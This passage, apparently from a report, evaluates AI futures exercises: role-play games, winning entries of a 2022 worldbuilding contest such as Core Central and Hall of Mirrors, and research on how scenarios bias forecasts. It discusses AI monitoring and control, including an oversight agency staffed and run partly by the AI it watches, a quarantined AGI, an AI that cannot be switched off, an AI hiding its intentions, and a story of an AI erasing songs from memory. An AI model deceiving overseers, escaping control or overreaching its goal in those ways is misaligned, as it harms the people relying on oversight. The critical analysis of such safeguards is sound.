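Supporters of role-play sometimes make the stronger claim that it forecasts decisions better than experts do. Avin and colleagues base this on work by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, who compared forecasts of conflicts with the decisions people actually made. When the researchers asked experts and novices to imagine themselves in the other side's position, both groups forecast very badly. When people acted out the roles with each other, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. Avin and colleagues give no figures for the difference.

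A plausible explanation for the result is that people in a role-play respond to the other side's actual replies, while a person thinking alone has to imagine each offer, reply and reaction, and a mistake at any step spoils the rest. If this is right, the result supports games with opposing teams but offers little support to RAND's format, where nobody plays China and the players have to guess its reaction.

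The result may not carry over well to AI. The outcome of an ordinary conflict depends mostly on what people decide, but the outcome of an AI race also depends on how hard alignment is and how fast AI improves, which players can't learn by negotiating with each other. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator determines whether advanced AI is safe, so a group could correctly predict what every politician would do and still be wrong about the outcome.

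The length of the games makes this worse. If role-players predict each decision correctly 80% of the time, which would be very good, and their errors are independent, they will get five decisions in a row right about 33% of the time and ten in a row about 11% of the time. A game about AI involves dozens of decisions over several years. Role-play might therefore be much better at predicting how a government will respond to one ultimatum than at predicting what the world will be like in 2035.

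Roles also bias the people who play them. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with the same data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role. This bias may help when the aim is to predict what a chief executive will do, because real chief executives presumably share it. It is harmful when players still believe, after the game, what their character had reasons to believe. Vivid experiences can also distort people's sense of probability, so a player's report that a game changed their mind is not evidence that it improved their judgement.

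Part of the claim can now be tested. Some early role-plays were set as early as 2020, with turns of one or two years, so their first few turns cover years that have now passed. The facilitators also have notes on at least some of the later games. They could list what players did about export controls, company mergers or AI treaties, mix in expert forecasts from the same time, and ask outsiders to score both against what happened. The scoring would take a few weeks at most. None of the three questions in the 43-game study concerned accuracy.

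## What futures do people imagine, and what do they leave out?

Worldbuilders decide everything about a future alone or with a few friends, rather than discovering how it turns out by bargaining as players in a role-play do, so the finished world shows fairly directly what its makers hope for and what they overlook. The eight top winners of the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest are useful to study because the institute interviewed all the teams for a podcast series. Its *Imagine A World* (2023) lists one world in first place, three in second and four in third, although the institute had advertised only two second prizes.

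The contest organizers asked for plausible worlds that people would want to live in, and stated explicitly that these were not predictions. An entry therefore doesn't fail because its world is unlikely. In the table, "presumably" marks an inference from other details of the imagined world.

| World | Who has power over AI | How AGI stays safe | Most important new institution | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
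| To Light (first) | An international alliance, which builds one safe AGI | Tests reveal what an AI intends and expects before its release | The alliance | People who refuse life-extending medicine |
| Core Central (second) | One AGI system with many branches, working inside every government | Researchers analyse its intentions, and a UN agency watches its branches | The Preservation and Alignment Organisation | Dictators, and countries that used to dominate others |
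| Peace Through Prophecy (second) | Governments that have learned to decide and cooperate better | Countries recognise the danger and agree on a plan | Prediction markets | Presumably countries that reform late |
| Crossing Points (second) | Presumably the operators of large, costly AGIs | Heavy regulation keeps most people away from them | A virtual arena where countries compete instead of fighting | Manual workers, most of whom lose their jobs |
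| AI for the People (third) | Ordinary citizens | AIs, people and animals come to share goals | Randomly chosen committees that make laws | Presumably professional politicians |
| Digital Nations (third) | Many "digital persons", some of whom found nations | People raise them in digital nurseries | Nations without territory | Poor countries hit by climate change |
| Hall of Mirrors (third) | One company holds the only AGI, and weaker AI is everywhere | Quarantine | Media bubbles run by AI | People trapped in exploitative bubbles |
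| Computing Counsel (third) | Rival companies, and customers with AI advisers | No safeguard in the institute's summary | AI advisers | People addicted to AI art made just for them |

Three of the worlds, To Light, Core Central and Peace Through Prophecy, depend on governments cooperating. Crossing Points and Hall of Mirrors mostly keep people and AGI apart. The remaining three depend on good relations between people and AIs. These have the biggest gap, because they assume AI is friendly, which is what the writer had to explain.

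Most of the losers are people whom readers won't miss much, such as dictators, or people who chose their fate. In Mako Yass's To Light, for example, every human gets an equal share of humanity's future resources, which would presumably mean that today's rich give up nearly all their advantage. But the main remaining conflict is over Brightmoss, a free medicine that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Some people in low-tech communities refuse to take it. Yass said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about To Light that nobody yet knows how the equal shares would work. To Light therefore has very little about people who refuse to hand over their property, though they would probably cause more trouble than people who refuse a medicine.

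Crossing Points and Digital Nations are exceptions, because a manual worker who loses a job to a machine, or an islander whose home is sinking, has done nothing to deserve it.

### Core Central

Seven researchers at two Cambridge centres imagined Core Central, a future that CSER, one of the centres, calls Meraki. In it, a single AGI system helps run the whole world by 2045. Its main computer lies underground in a part of Antarctica that no country claims, and it directs continental and regional "cores" and others for fields such as health. Signals between continents are slow compared with the system's thinking, so the local cores make many decisions themselves. The team took this idea from octopuses, which have much of their brain in their arms. Most people hardly notice the cores. They deal with Avatars, cheerful AIs that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats and constantly exchange information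 with the cores.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about this world, team members John Burden and Henry Shevlin explain how governments come to accept the system. Countries in Europe, South America and Africa first form closer unions, partly for trade. Some governments then bring in the AI, their people live visibly better, and leaders elsewhere find it hard to justify staying out. By 2043 every government has joined. The timeline ends just before countries vote on merging into one.

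The team wanted a single AGI because two very powerful ones with slightly different values might fight over how best to help humanity, with people caught in between. This is a reasonable worry, but somebody then has to stop everyone else from building a second AGI. The team expected technology companies to object and said this would need "proper outreach", which is unlikely to satisfy a company that expects to earn billions. The world needs a force that can stop such a company, and its absence is one of the most important gaps in the team's account.

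The safety measures begin when several scares about runaway AI push researchers to work on control. As an example, the team retold a story from an online video in which a company builds an AI to remove unlicensed music from the internet. The AI notices that people also remember unlicensed songs, so it erases decades of music from human memory. Nobody dies, and the AI is only trying to protect musicians.

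In Core Central, researchers use "intent analysis" to examine how an AI plans to reach its goal as well as the goal itself. This lets them reject a harmful plan for a harmless-sounding goal, such as protecting copyright by removing songs from people's brains. The scenario's team admitted that the technical details don't exist yet and that an AI might deceive itself about its own intentions.

In one scenario, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a UN agency, takes over after AGI arrives. About 10,000 people work there alongside parts of the AI system. They check that the system considers the values of many cultures, and they look for cores that have gone wrong, which Core Central then removes.

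This arrangement might catch a faulty branch, but it offers little protection if Core Central is at fault. CSER's summary describes the agency as the first social institution that an AI system created. The AI also supplies some of its staff and carries out the removals, so the agency is not independent of the system it oversees. The team recognised part of the problem, and said the agency could only keep an aligned system aligned. The agency is the most important institution in this world, but it starts work only after researchers have solved the hardest problem, which is aligning the system in the first place. Funding for that research rose enormously from the late 2020s.

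The team also had to deal with surveillance, since the cores need a lot of data to make good decisions. One member assumed that people could opt out, and found data collection less disturbing when no human looks at the data. But people who share their data may receive more benefits from the system. A healthy 30-year-old could probably do without those benefits, but someone who needs the best medical care could not. Governments face the same pressure, because a country that stays out falls behind its neighbours. One of the two interviewees said he was still unsure how he felt about that.

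Some people in this world want their own weaker AI systems outside the network. The team left this dispute for the AI and the government to settle after 2045.

### Hall of Mirrors

Hall of Mirrors is almost the reverse of Core Central. Its AGI, Siren, has hardly any influence, and governments have lost much of theirs. The world is mostly the work of Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Matija Franklin, a doctoral student in AI ethics, helped edit it, and Bryce Hidysmith wrote the stories and music.

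In the imagined future of Hall of Mirrors, the AI company DeepMind keeps Siren in strict quarantine. It screens everyone who has contact with Siren, and monitors even people who have only heard music Siren composed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about Hall of Mirrors, Vassar believes the world would end almost immediately if Siren had more than the tiniest effect on it.

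Everybody else uses weaker AI, though most people can't tell the difference. It entertains and advises them, and gradually draws them into media bubbles. People in different bubbles no longer agree on what is real. The largest bubble is Chinese, and machines there watch people closely and help them show proper gratitude to their parents. The second largest may be the hundreds of millions of people whom AI keeps in pornographic worlds. Others live peacefully in retirement homes with more tasteful illusions.

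In this world, AI could do nearly all office work, but people keep their office jobs for political and personal reasons. They spend their days on office politics and recover with AI therapists. Most people owe more than they own, but by policy they keep receiving credit. Energy is almost free, travel is cheap, and medicine is much better. Cryptocurrency hides wealth so well that kidnapping gangs have some of the best records of who is rich, and start-ups buy these records to find investors.

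This world is hard to call aspirational. Vassar argued that a realistic future can be both strange and tolerable, and that most people in his would lead calm lives. But he thought it more than 70% likely, perhaps more than 80%, that such a society would fall apart well before reaching the state he described. He tried not to rely on lucky events with a probability below about 10%, but a scenario that depends on several events above that limit can still be very unlikely. For example, if a scenario depends on three independent events that each have a 20% chance, its overall chance is 0.8%.

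The contest's rules, which required AGI by 2040, explain much of this. Vassar's entry was not his forecast. He said in 2023 that he expected AGI to develop much more slowly than in his story, and that people would survive for that reason. He found it "extremely contrived" that people would handle such an early AGI well enough to have any real chance. So he put one AGI in the world and allowed it to do almost nothing, which satisfies the rule while keeping the future close to one without AGI.

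The team also removed a scenario that Vassar considered realistic, in which mainstream Democrats allow blatant fraud in the 2032 presidential election that installs the comedian Jon Stewart as a third-party president. Franklin thought this was too political. He was probably right about the audience, but if other teams made similar choices, the entries will make politics look tamer than their writers expect.

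### Did entrants think alignment was hard?

Jackson Wagner, a co-creator of Peace Through Prophecy, remarked in the Future of Life Institute's launch thread that many entries barely treated alignment as difficult, even if they were pessimistic about other things. The winners' accounts of how their worlds kept AGI safe only partly fit this description.

Four of the eight clearly treat alignment as a serious problem. Yass expects developers to eventually train a system that abruptly starts making its own plans and can't be switched off. He argues that people usually make mistakes when they first try something, and that in this case they would not get a second attempt.

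In *Appendix to a safe path*, Yass writes that arguments about future danger haven't moved governments enough, and proposes that researchers demonstrate the danger safely. For example, they might test a new AI and report that the AI predicts humans will die out within 50 years of its release. He expects the shock to lead governments to ban risky work everywhere and set up an international project, in which the best researchers build a safe AGI together in secure virtual spaces.

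The plan is one of the most specific in the winning worlds, but it has the obvious weakness of requiring a way to find out what an AI really expects, even if the AI tries to hide it. Core Central's intent analysis needs much the same ability. Anyone who could reliably read an AI's intentions would already have solved a large part of alignment, so both worlds assume the breakthrough that readers most need explained. The two teams' agreement on what tool is missing is still useful, though both had probably read similar work on AI risk.

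Vassar avoided the problem by locking the AGI up. He said this was necessary unless people could make thousands of years' worth of philosophical progress in 20 years, an idea he found laughable. In Wagner's summary of Peace Through Prophecy, misaligned AI is a threat that a better-run civilisation would recognise. Governments use prediction markets and better ways of voting to make wiser decisions. Other countries copy them to keep up economically, and together they agree on a solid plan for safe superintelligence. This explains who would adopt a plan and why, but not what the plan would contain.

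The other four worlds fit Wagner's complaint better. Digital Nations does include some limits. Its digital persons may be averse to improving themselves and able to think only up to a fixed speed, which would prevent a sudden explosion of ability. But the scenario simply assumes these traits. The strict regulation in Crossing Points controls who uses an AGI, not the AGI's goals. In AI for the People and Computing Counsel, AIs and people grow closer over time, and little in the institute's summaries suggests that this could have gone badly wrong.

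*Team Harmonic AGI's Answers*, an entry outside the top eight, is even closer to what Wagner described. Its response to the safety question begins in 2022, when a new method called Unity Logic leads parts of the AI industry to stop optimising for speed and money and pursue harmony instead. The method's name describes the desired result, but a sceptical reader would want to know how the method achieves it.

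All four worlds that take alignment seriously came from people who already knew the debate. The Cambridge team included researchers on existential risk, Vassar had run an organisation devoted to the subject, and both Wagner and Yass had discussed the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum. Yass entered because critics there said the rules were impossible to satisfy, and he thought their argument had gaps. Newcomers apparently did not discover how hard alignment is by entering the contest. If an organiser wants newcomers to learn this, a short reading list would probably help more than another question about safety.

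### The timelines after four years

The timelines begin in 2022, so their first years have already passed. Each complete timeline has two events a year, which makes ten events for 2022 to 2026, or 80 across eight complete timelines.

The Digital Nations team imagined countries that continue online without depending on territory. Some months later, Tuvalu, a Pacific state threatened by rising seas, became the first country to "go virtual", as the Future of Life Institute put it. The institute publicised this as a success and concluded that ideas that sound far-fetched can quickly become reality.

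This one match is almost no evidence that worldbuilders can predict the future. Tuvalu has taken steps towards preserving its statehood and services online, but the entry imagined much more, a world of digital nations. The institute also noticed the match afterwards, among a great many possible ones. If all 144 teams had submitted complete timelines, they would have listed 1,440 events for these five years. Even if each event had only a 1% chance of happening, about 14 would have come true.

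In Digital Nations, language models and similar systems stop improving in the near future, and AGI later comes from programs modelled more closely on the brain. Language models have instead kept improving rapidly through 2026, a difference that matters for safety. In 2023, Vassar said that current AI was already broader than he had expected five years earlier.

Digital Nations and Core Central both assume routes to AGI that suit their safety measures. In Digital Nations, digital persons can grow up in nurseries because their minds develop somewhat like a child's. In Core Central, researchers can analyse an AGI's intentions because they based its structure on the human brain. If AGI develops from language models, readers who want to borrow either measure would have to show that it works on a different kind of mind. Reading the scenarios this way shows which proposals depend on a background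 assumption that now looks doubtful, which is more useful than a score for accuracy.

Yass and the Cambridge team were more accurate in expecting frightening incidents. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter of 1 August 2026, titled *The most urgent warning shot yet*, covered a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for a slowdown option. In To Light, a shock of this sort leads to a worldwide ban on risky work, but no such ban has followed so far. It is also much easier to predict that there will be scares than to predict an event and its date, and the governments' response was always the more doubtful part of the story.

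Missed events don't disqualify an entry, because entrants weren't asked for forecasts. But the misses can show how far behind schedule a plan is. In Core Central, a large rise in alignment funding starts in the late 2020s, about a decade before AGI. If the funding comes five years late and AGI isn't delayed, researchers will have about half as long to solve alignment.

### Who did the imagining

The Future of Life Institute counted entrants from 44 countries, but the top winners came from a much narrower group. Of the 28 people on the eight winning teams, twelve worked or studied at British universities (seven at Cambridge, three at Bristol and one each at Edinburgh and University College London), and another was a British civil servant. The three members of the Digital Nations team lived in Kenya while writing, and included an entrepreneur, an aid worker and the co-founder of a science-education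 platform. Yass lives in Auckland. The institute's descriptions place none of the winners in China, India or South America, although its ground rules gave all three an important part in the world of 2045. This matters in Hall of Mirrors, whose largest community is a Chinese society that Vassar imagined from outside.

Winning teams averaged 3.5 people, compared with about 2.4 for all entrants. Larger teams may have produced better worlds, or they may have had more time to fill in a demanding form. Team size also seems to have affected the content. Burden and Shevlin said having seven authors with different views made Core Central messier and more realistic, with no single story running through it. Yass wrote To Light alone, and the podcast's host thought it had one of the most complete transformations of any entry.

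Teams tended to imagine the world being saved by institutions close to their own work. The Cambridge researchers, who study catastrophic risks, invented an international agency that monitors AI. AI for the People, whose team included a co-creator of the Occupy Wall Street protest movement, describes a world where randomly chosen citizens make the laws. The team from Kenya considered how poor countries facing climate change could keep a say in world affairs. One member of the Crossing Points team studied how accessible technology is for old people, and the team's world is about people whom designers forget.

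Inviting different people is useful because a person who works with the elderly will notice problems that an AI researcher misses. But the organiser also largely chooses the futures by choosing the entrants and judges. Eight worlds are too few to separate the effect of a profession from individual tastes, and the teams chose their own members.

Iowa State University's *Students use humanities social science research to imagine game worlds* (2024) describes a contest in which two successful proposals would have broken the Future of Life Institute's rule against dystopias. Quinn Young, an aerospace engineering student, and Lev Schaul, who studied computer science, won the $750 first prize for Eikre, a world where an AI spreads through people's brains like a virus. It tries to "optimize" them, and in the process takes away the qualities that make them human. Another successful proposal had a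 Marxist-Leninist "super-mind".

*Existential Hope Worldbuilding 1st place Cities of Orare*, which won the Foresight Institute's worldbuilding challenge, describes a future in which people across Africa and then around the world adopt an innovation that decentralises government, and health and the economy improve greatly. In Core Central, the world instead ends up close to having a single government, although more people are still promised a say. A good future can apparently be very centralised or very decentralised, and the contests give no way of telling which would be safer. The students and the Foresight Institute's winner worked from different instructions, so the differences may come from the instructions as much as from the people.

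Other methods can fill some of these gaps. The Centre for Future Generations' method made its staff consider futures in which countries fail to reach a binding safety agreement. A contest that requires a happy ending gives entrants no reason to explore that failure. Role-play would test Core Central's assumption that even today's most powerful countries eventually join. The team conceded that these countries might lose their relative position, so a player acting as the American president might refuse to join.

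AI tools, which the Foresight Institute allowed in its 2026 challenge, may also affect how varied the imagined futures are. If many entrants ask the same few models for ideas, they may get the same institutions and plots, and a contest with twice as many entries might contain few additional ideas. Entrants wrote their 2022 worlds before ChatGPT existed, so those could be a rough baseline, although the 2026 challenge also differed in other ways. It would be fairer to give AI tools to a random half of the entrants in one contest and count the distinct institutions each half invents.

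## Does imagining a future in detail improve judgment or distort it?

Adding details to an imagined future can make it more convincing but cannot make it more probable. Core Central, one of the winning worlds of 2022, seems more real because its main computer lies under Antarctica and its monitoring agency has about 10,000 staff, but each of these details could turn out differently. A world in which one AGI helps every government is at least as likely as a world that has both that AGI and a computer under Antarctica, because the first description covers every world that fits the second. Readers tend to feel that the detailed version is more likely because it is easier to picture.

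### The arithmetic of a timeline

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 contest asked for two events for every year from 2022 to 2045, or 48 in all. If a writer were so well informed that each event had a 95% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance that the first two both happen would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that every event so far has happened would fall below half at the fourteenth event, and the chance that all 48 happen would be about 9%. With a more realistic 80% for each event, the chance that all 48 happen would be about 1 in 45,000.

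The same writer can expect about 46 of the 48 events to happen, so a timeline this accurate would still probably contain a mistake. How much a mistake matters depends on how much the story relies on that event. Core Central would work just as well if its computer ended up in Canada, but it would fail if researchers couldn't analyse an AI's intentions. If a plan for safe AGI relies on only three events, each with a 95% chance, the chance that all three happen is about 86%.

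Events in a real history affect one another, which often makes the whole sequence more likely than if they were independent. Suppose an entrant's world includes a frightening accident, after which governments set up an international agency to inspect AI systems. If the accident has a 10% chance, and governments would found the agency with a probability of 60% after an accident but only 2% without one, the agency's overall chance is 7.8%. Treating the two events as independent would put the chance of both at 10% times 7.8%, or less than 1%. The correct figure is 10% times 60%, or 6%. Similarly, if the 48 events fell into eight independent groups, and the events in each group either all happened or none did, the chance of the whole timeline would be 66% instead of 9%.

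However, a story can never be more probable than its least probable event. Some events also make others less likely. For example, a world with accidents bad enough to make two rival governments accept inspectors is probably also more likely to suffer the global catastrophe that the contest's rules excluded. And if 95% is the chance of each event given that everything earlier in the timeline has happened, it already accounts for how the events are connected, and the probability of the whole story is again about 9%.

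Any complete history of 24 years is very improbable, including the one that will actually happen, so none of this counts against an entry as a piece of imagination. But people make a mistake when they judge a story's probability by how coherent it is.

### How imagining changes estimates

Merely imagining an event can make people think it more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this effect. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it did not change their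 predictions of the team's record.

Asking some students to also explain the event they had imagined made no difference. Carroll thought people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. If this is right, a picture or a three-minute film could shift expectations about AI as much as a careful account of causes.

Imagining an event can change both what people expect and what they do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested, and those people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. They also found that homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. An organiser who wants to motivate people may welcome this effect, but it is a problem for anyone who wants good estimates, because people learn nothing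 about their chance of being arrested by picturing it.

A scenario links several events by cause and effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested how such links affect judgment, using 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The longer story seemed more than three times as likely, although an invasion of Poland is only one of the ways relations could have broken down.

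Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a danger that the other had overlooked, in which case the scenario corrected an estimate that was too low. This possibility may be the best argument for using scenarios in forecasting.

Tversky and Kahneman showed 115 students two statements side by side and asked which was more probable: that a man picked at random had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second statement cannot be more probable than the first, yet 58% chose it. When the heart attack and the age belonged to two different men, only 29% made the mistake. The familiar link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to account for about half of the errors.

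Tversky and Kahneman concluded from problems about crimes and motives that mentioning a cause tends to make an event seem more likely when the cause explains the event well, is fairly likely itself, and would not have occurred to people right away. Good scenario writers look for such causes, so the better the writer, the less readers should trust their sense of how likely the story is.

Scenarios also tend to favour a plan's success over its failure. A plan succeeds through one series of steps, each of which looks likely, but it can fail in many ways, each of which looks unlikely. A contest entry with a timeline that ends in safe AGI follows that one series and has no room for all the possible failures, though together they may be far more probable than success.

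The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many of these errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Asking for percentages is apparently not enough, since 65% of 147 students in another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests still gave a higher percentage for men over 55 with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. But an organiser could easily try Gigerenzer's idea by asking participants to imagine 1,000 futures that start from today and say in how many of them governments set up an inspection agency.

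### Experts whose probabilities added up to 158%

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. His 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes an exercise in which experts imagined various ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%, according to *Mind Wide Open*, a blog post about the book.

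An expert who considers possible futures one at a time can easily overestimate their combined probability. An expert on Canada, for example, might imagine Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. Each story seems more likely once the expert has worked it out, but the expert forgets to lower the probability of the others.

Dividing every number by 1.58 would not correct the estimates, because the exercise did not inflate them all by the same factor. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and larger for scenarios with more detail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert starts with 70% for a united Canada and 15%, 10% and 5% for three kinds of break-up. After the exercise, the expert still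 gives unity 70% but now gives the break-ups 40%, 28% and 20%, for a total of 158%. Dividing by 1.58 lowers unity to 44%, so the chance of a break-up has risen from 30% to 56% even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

Open-minded experts were the most vulnerable to distortion in Tetlock's exercise. He called experts who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who interpret the world through one favourite theory hedgehogs. Foxes usually forecast better, but Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) note in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he could push more foxes than hedgehogs into giving probabilities that added up to more than one. When he pointed out the error, the hedgehogs tended to return to their original numbers, while the foxes moved towards the proportions they had reached during the exercise.

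The evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate is weaker, and LeCompte describes it as limited. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another blog post on the book, reports that the foxes' accuracy scores fell, while the hedgehogs' scores stayed the same because they dismissed any scenario that did not fit their theory. The totals above 100% are the firmer result, because they are wrong whatever happens.

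AI exercises combine most of the conditions that made the effect larger. Specialists in a subject were more susceptible than other people, and most groups that played Intelligence Rising included people who worked in AI or were training to. The scenarios are detailed, and nearly all describe enormous change. Tetlock's experts could at least draw on the long histories of the countries they were thinking about.

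### What scenario planning does for decisions

Scenario planners reasonably reply that experts are usually too sure of themselves, so a method that makes more futures seem possible might bring their confidence closer to what they know. Schoemaker (1993) suggested that scenario planning works by using some biases, such as the conjunction fallacy (judging a combination of events more likely than one of its parts), to counteract others, such as overconfidence.

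In his study, business students forecast quantities such as a company's profit margin and gave a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. For example, a student who had expected a margin between 8% and 10% might now say between 5% and 12%. This is an improvement only if the old ranges missed the true value too often. The study also had no control group. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) ran an experiment that did have one and found the opposite effect. Psychology undergraduates who had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts 50 years ahead, such as the murder rate in Chicago, than those who had not.

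Students are a poor substitute for executives with decades of experience, so in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied experts who were helping American transport agencies decide what to build over the next 30 years. At three one-day workshops, experts first said which investments the agency should make and how confident they were. Each expert then read one of three or four scenarios, discussed it in a group, and judged how useful each road, port or railway would be in that future. Finally, the groups compared results, and the experts answered the original questions again.

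In the first workshop, the experts changed 55% of their 343 judgments, revising either the recommendation or their confidence in it. In the second, they changed 69% of 285. The changes in confidence cancelled out overall, and the average in the second workshop was 0.811 before and 0.814 after, on a scale where 1 is certainty. The experts did come to prefer more flexible investments, which is sensible after seeing four different futures.

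The workshops had no control group either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. Some of the changes may have come from spending a day with well-informed colleagues, and a control group that discussed the same investments without scenarios would have shown how many.

After working with a single scenario, experts became more favourable to investments that were useful in it and less favourable to the others. This is worrying because Phadnis and colleagues had assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the scenario an expert received was no evidence of which future was coming. An expert may have learned something real about a port by imagining a boom in trade, but a colleague given a different scenario would have learned something else. The effect looks similar to the one Carroll found in students, but here the participants were professionals and public money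 was at stake.

Experts could use the four scenarios without estimating which one would come true. They could see which investments were useful in most of the futures and wasteful in none, and which depended on one of them coming true. Officials could sort AI policies the same way. A system for reporting AI accidents might be worth having whether takeoff is fast or slow, while a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate is useful only if takeoff is slow.

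*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a large randomised test of whether training in scenarios makes forecasts more accurate. In the first year of the tournament, 1,593 people were randomly assigned to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, the same amount in probability, or no training. The scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and to use decision trees, but it also warned them not to overpredict change or let their probabilities exceed 100%. Tetlock was one of the researchers, and the training covered the error that his experts had made.

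The researchers scored forecasts from 0 for perfect to 2 for completely wrong, so always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Both kinds of training helped, but probability training helped more. Among people working alone, forecasts made in the first week of a question averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle weeks, people with no training and people with scenario training both averaged 0.40, while people with probability training averaged 0.36. The probability training taught people to start from how often similar things have happened before, which is good advice for predicting whether a prime minister will resign but harder to follow for AGI.

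*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training against biases improved forecasting accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, so the result may not extend to forecasts about 2045, but it is encouraging that such short training had a lasting effect.

Together, these studies suggest that scenarios are more useful for identifying which options to keep open than for predicting what will happen. But there is little evidence on how they affect decisions. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, all with students.

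### Is a story ever evidence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whose essay *Conjunction Fallacy* retells the experiment with the Istanbul forecasters, is also known for arguing against reasoning from fictional evidence. In terms of probability, the argument is that an observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A smoking engine is evidence of a fault because faulty engines smoke more often. But a novelist can write a novel about a rebellious robot, and sell it just as well, whether or not real AI would rebel, so the novel's existence should not change the reader's estimate of how likely a rebellion is.

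When an imagined future distorts judgment, it usually does so by becoming the starting point for discussion, even among people who would not cite a film as evidence. If somebody asks whether AI will be like the one in *The Terminator*, everyone then argues about how far reality will differ from it, although nothing had singled out that future from thousands of others. The same can happen with a friendly AI in a prize-winning film, or with a scenario that experts wrote and illustrated with charts.

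An expert's scenario provides some evidence because it shows what the expert considers plausible, but it conveys that judgment poorly. A reader of Hall of Mirrors could hardly have guessed how unlikely Michael Vassar thought it was that a society like the one it describes would survive so long. Asking the expert for a probability is much quicker.

The main reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that a story can be useful without being evidence about what will happen. Someone who writes out a plan step by step may find a missing step or a contradiction between two parts. Those flaws are in the plan itself, so finding them is useful however improbable the story is. For example, readers of Core Central can see that its monitoring agency depends on the AI it is supposed to monitor, even if they doubt that such an agency will ever exist.

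Finishing a story is much weaker evidence about a plan than failing to finish one. If a writer can't work out how the accident leads to the agency, the plan probably has a gap, though the writer may just lack imagination. But good prose can hide a gap even in a finished story. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. For AI, even feasibility is often in doubt, because a writer can describe researchers reading an AI's intentions without knowing whether anyone could do it.

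The case for detailed scenarios is strongest when people actively look for flaws in them. A contest could pay critics to identify the step each winning scenario depends on most, and publish their findings alongside the scenarios. Role-play already provides some of this testing, because other players can refuse to do what someone's plan requires.

### Safeguards

The experiments support three precautions. The first is to give people several contrasting scenarios. After a single scenario, the transport experts favoured choices that suited it, while after several they looked for choices that would work in different futures. The second is to make the scenarios equally detailed, because otherwise the most vivid will seem the most likely. The third is to include at least one future in which AI changes less than people expect, because scenario exercises tend to draw attention away from such outcomes.

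Considering several scenarios is not enough unless participants assign probabilities, since Tetlock's experts also considered more than one future. Participants should write down their estimates before they see any scenario and again afterwards, checking both times that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 100%. A first estimate made after the organiser's opening film is too late to serve as a baseline. In the transport workshops described in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016), participants gave their first answers two to six days in advance.

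An organiser can learn even more by assigning scenarios at random. Suppose 200 people estimate the chance of a binding international agreement on AI by 2035, and the average is 15%. Half of them then read a detailed story in which governments sign one, and half read an equally detailed story in which the talks collapse. If the averages move to 25% and 10%, most of that 15-point gap comes from which story people read. The organiser could then show everybody both results and ask what changed their minds. A participant who hadn't realised that inspectors would need access to private data centres has learned something, but one who can only picture the signing ceremony more easily should probably go back to the earlier number.

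The remaining precaution is to fix the background conditions, such as how hard alignment is and how fast takeoff goes, before anyone starts writing. This also addresses the "easy mode" objection, because writers can no longer choose the conditions that make their ending easiest. Participants should then estimate the chance of success under each condition. They might give an inspection agency a 30% chance of working if takeoff is slow and 5% if it is fast. If slow takeoff has a 20% chance, the agency's overall chance is 0.2 × 30% plus 0.8 × 5%, which is 10%. A contest that assumed only slow takeoff would leave participants with the 30% estimate.

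Some scenarios involve conditions beyond anything people know about. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* found that experts' edge grew when forecasters were told to assume that Iran would get nuclear weapons before 2022, but vanished when they were told to assume a nuclear war. AGI by 2040 is probably more like the nuclear war, because it would change so much else at once. An organiser who tells participants to assume it shouldn't expect specialists in trade or diplomacy to predict the consequences much better than other people.

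## Have these exercises changed what safety researchers work on?

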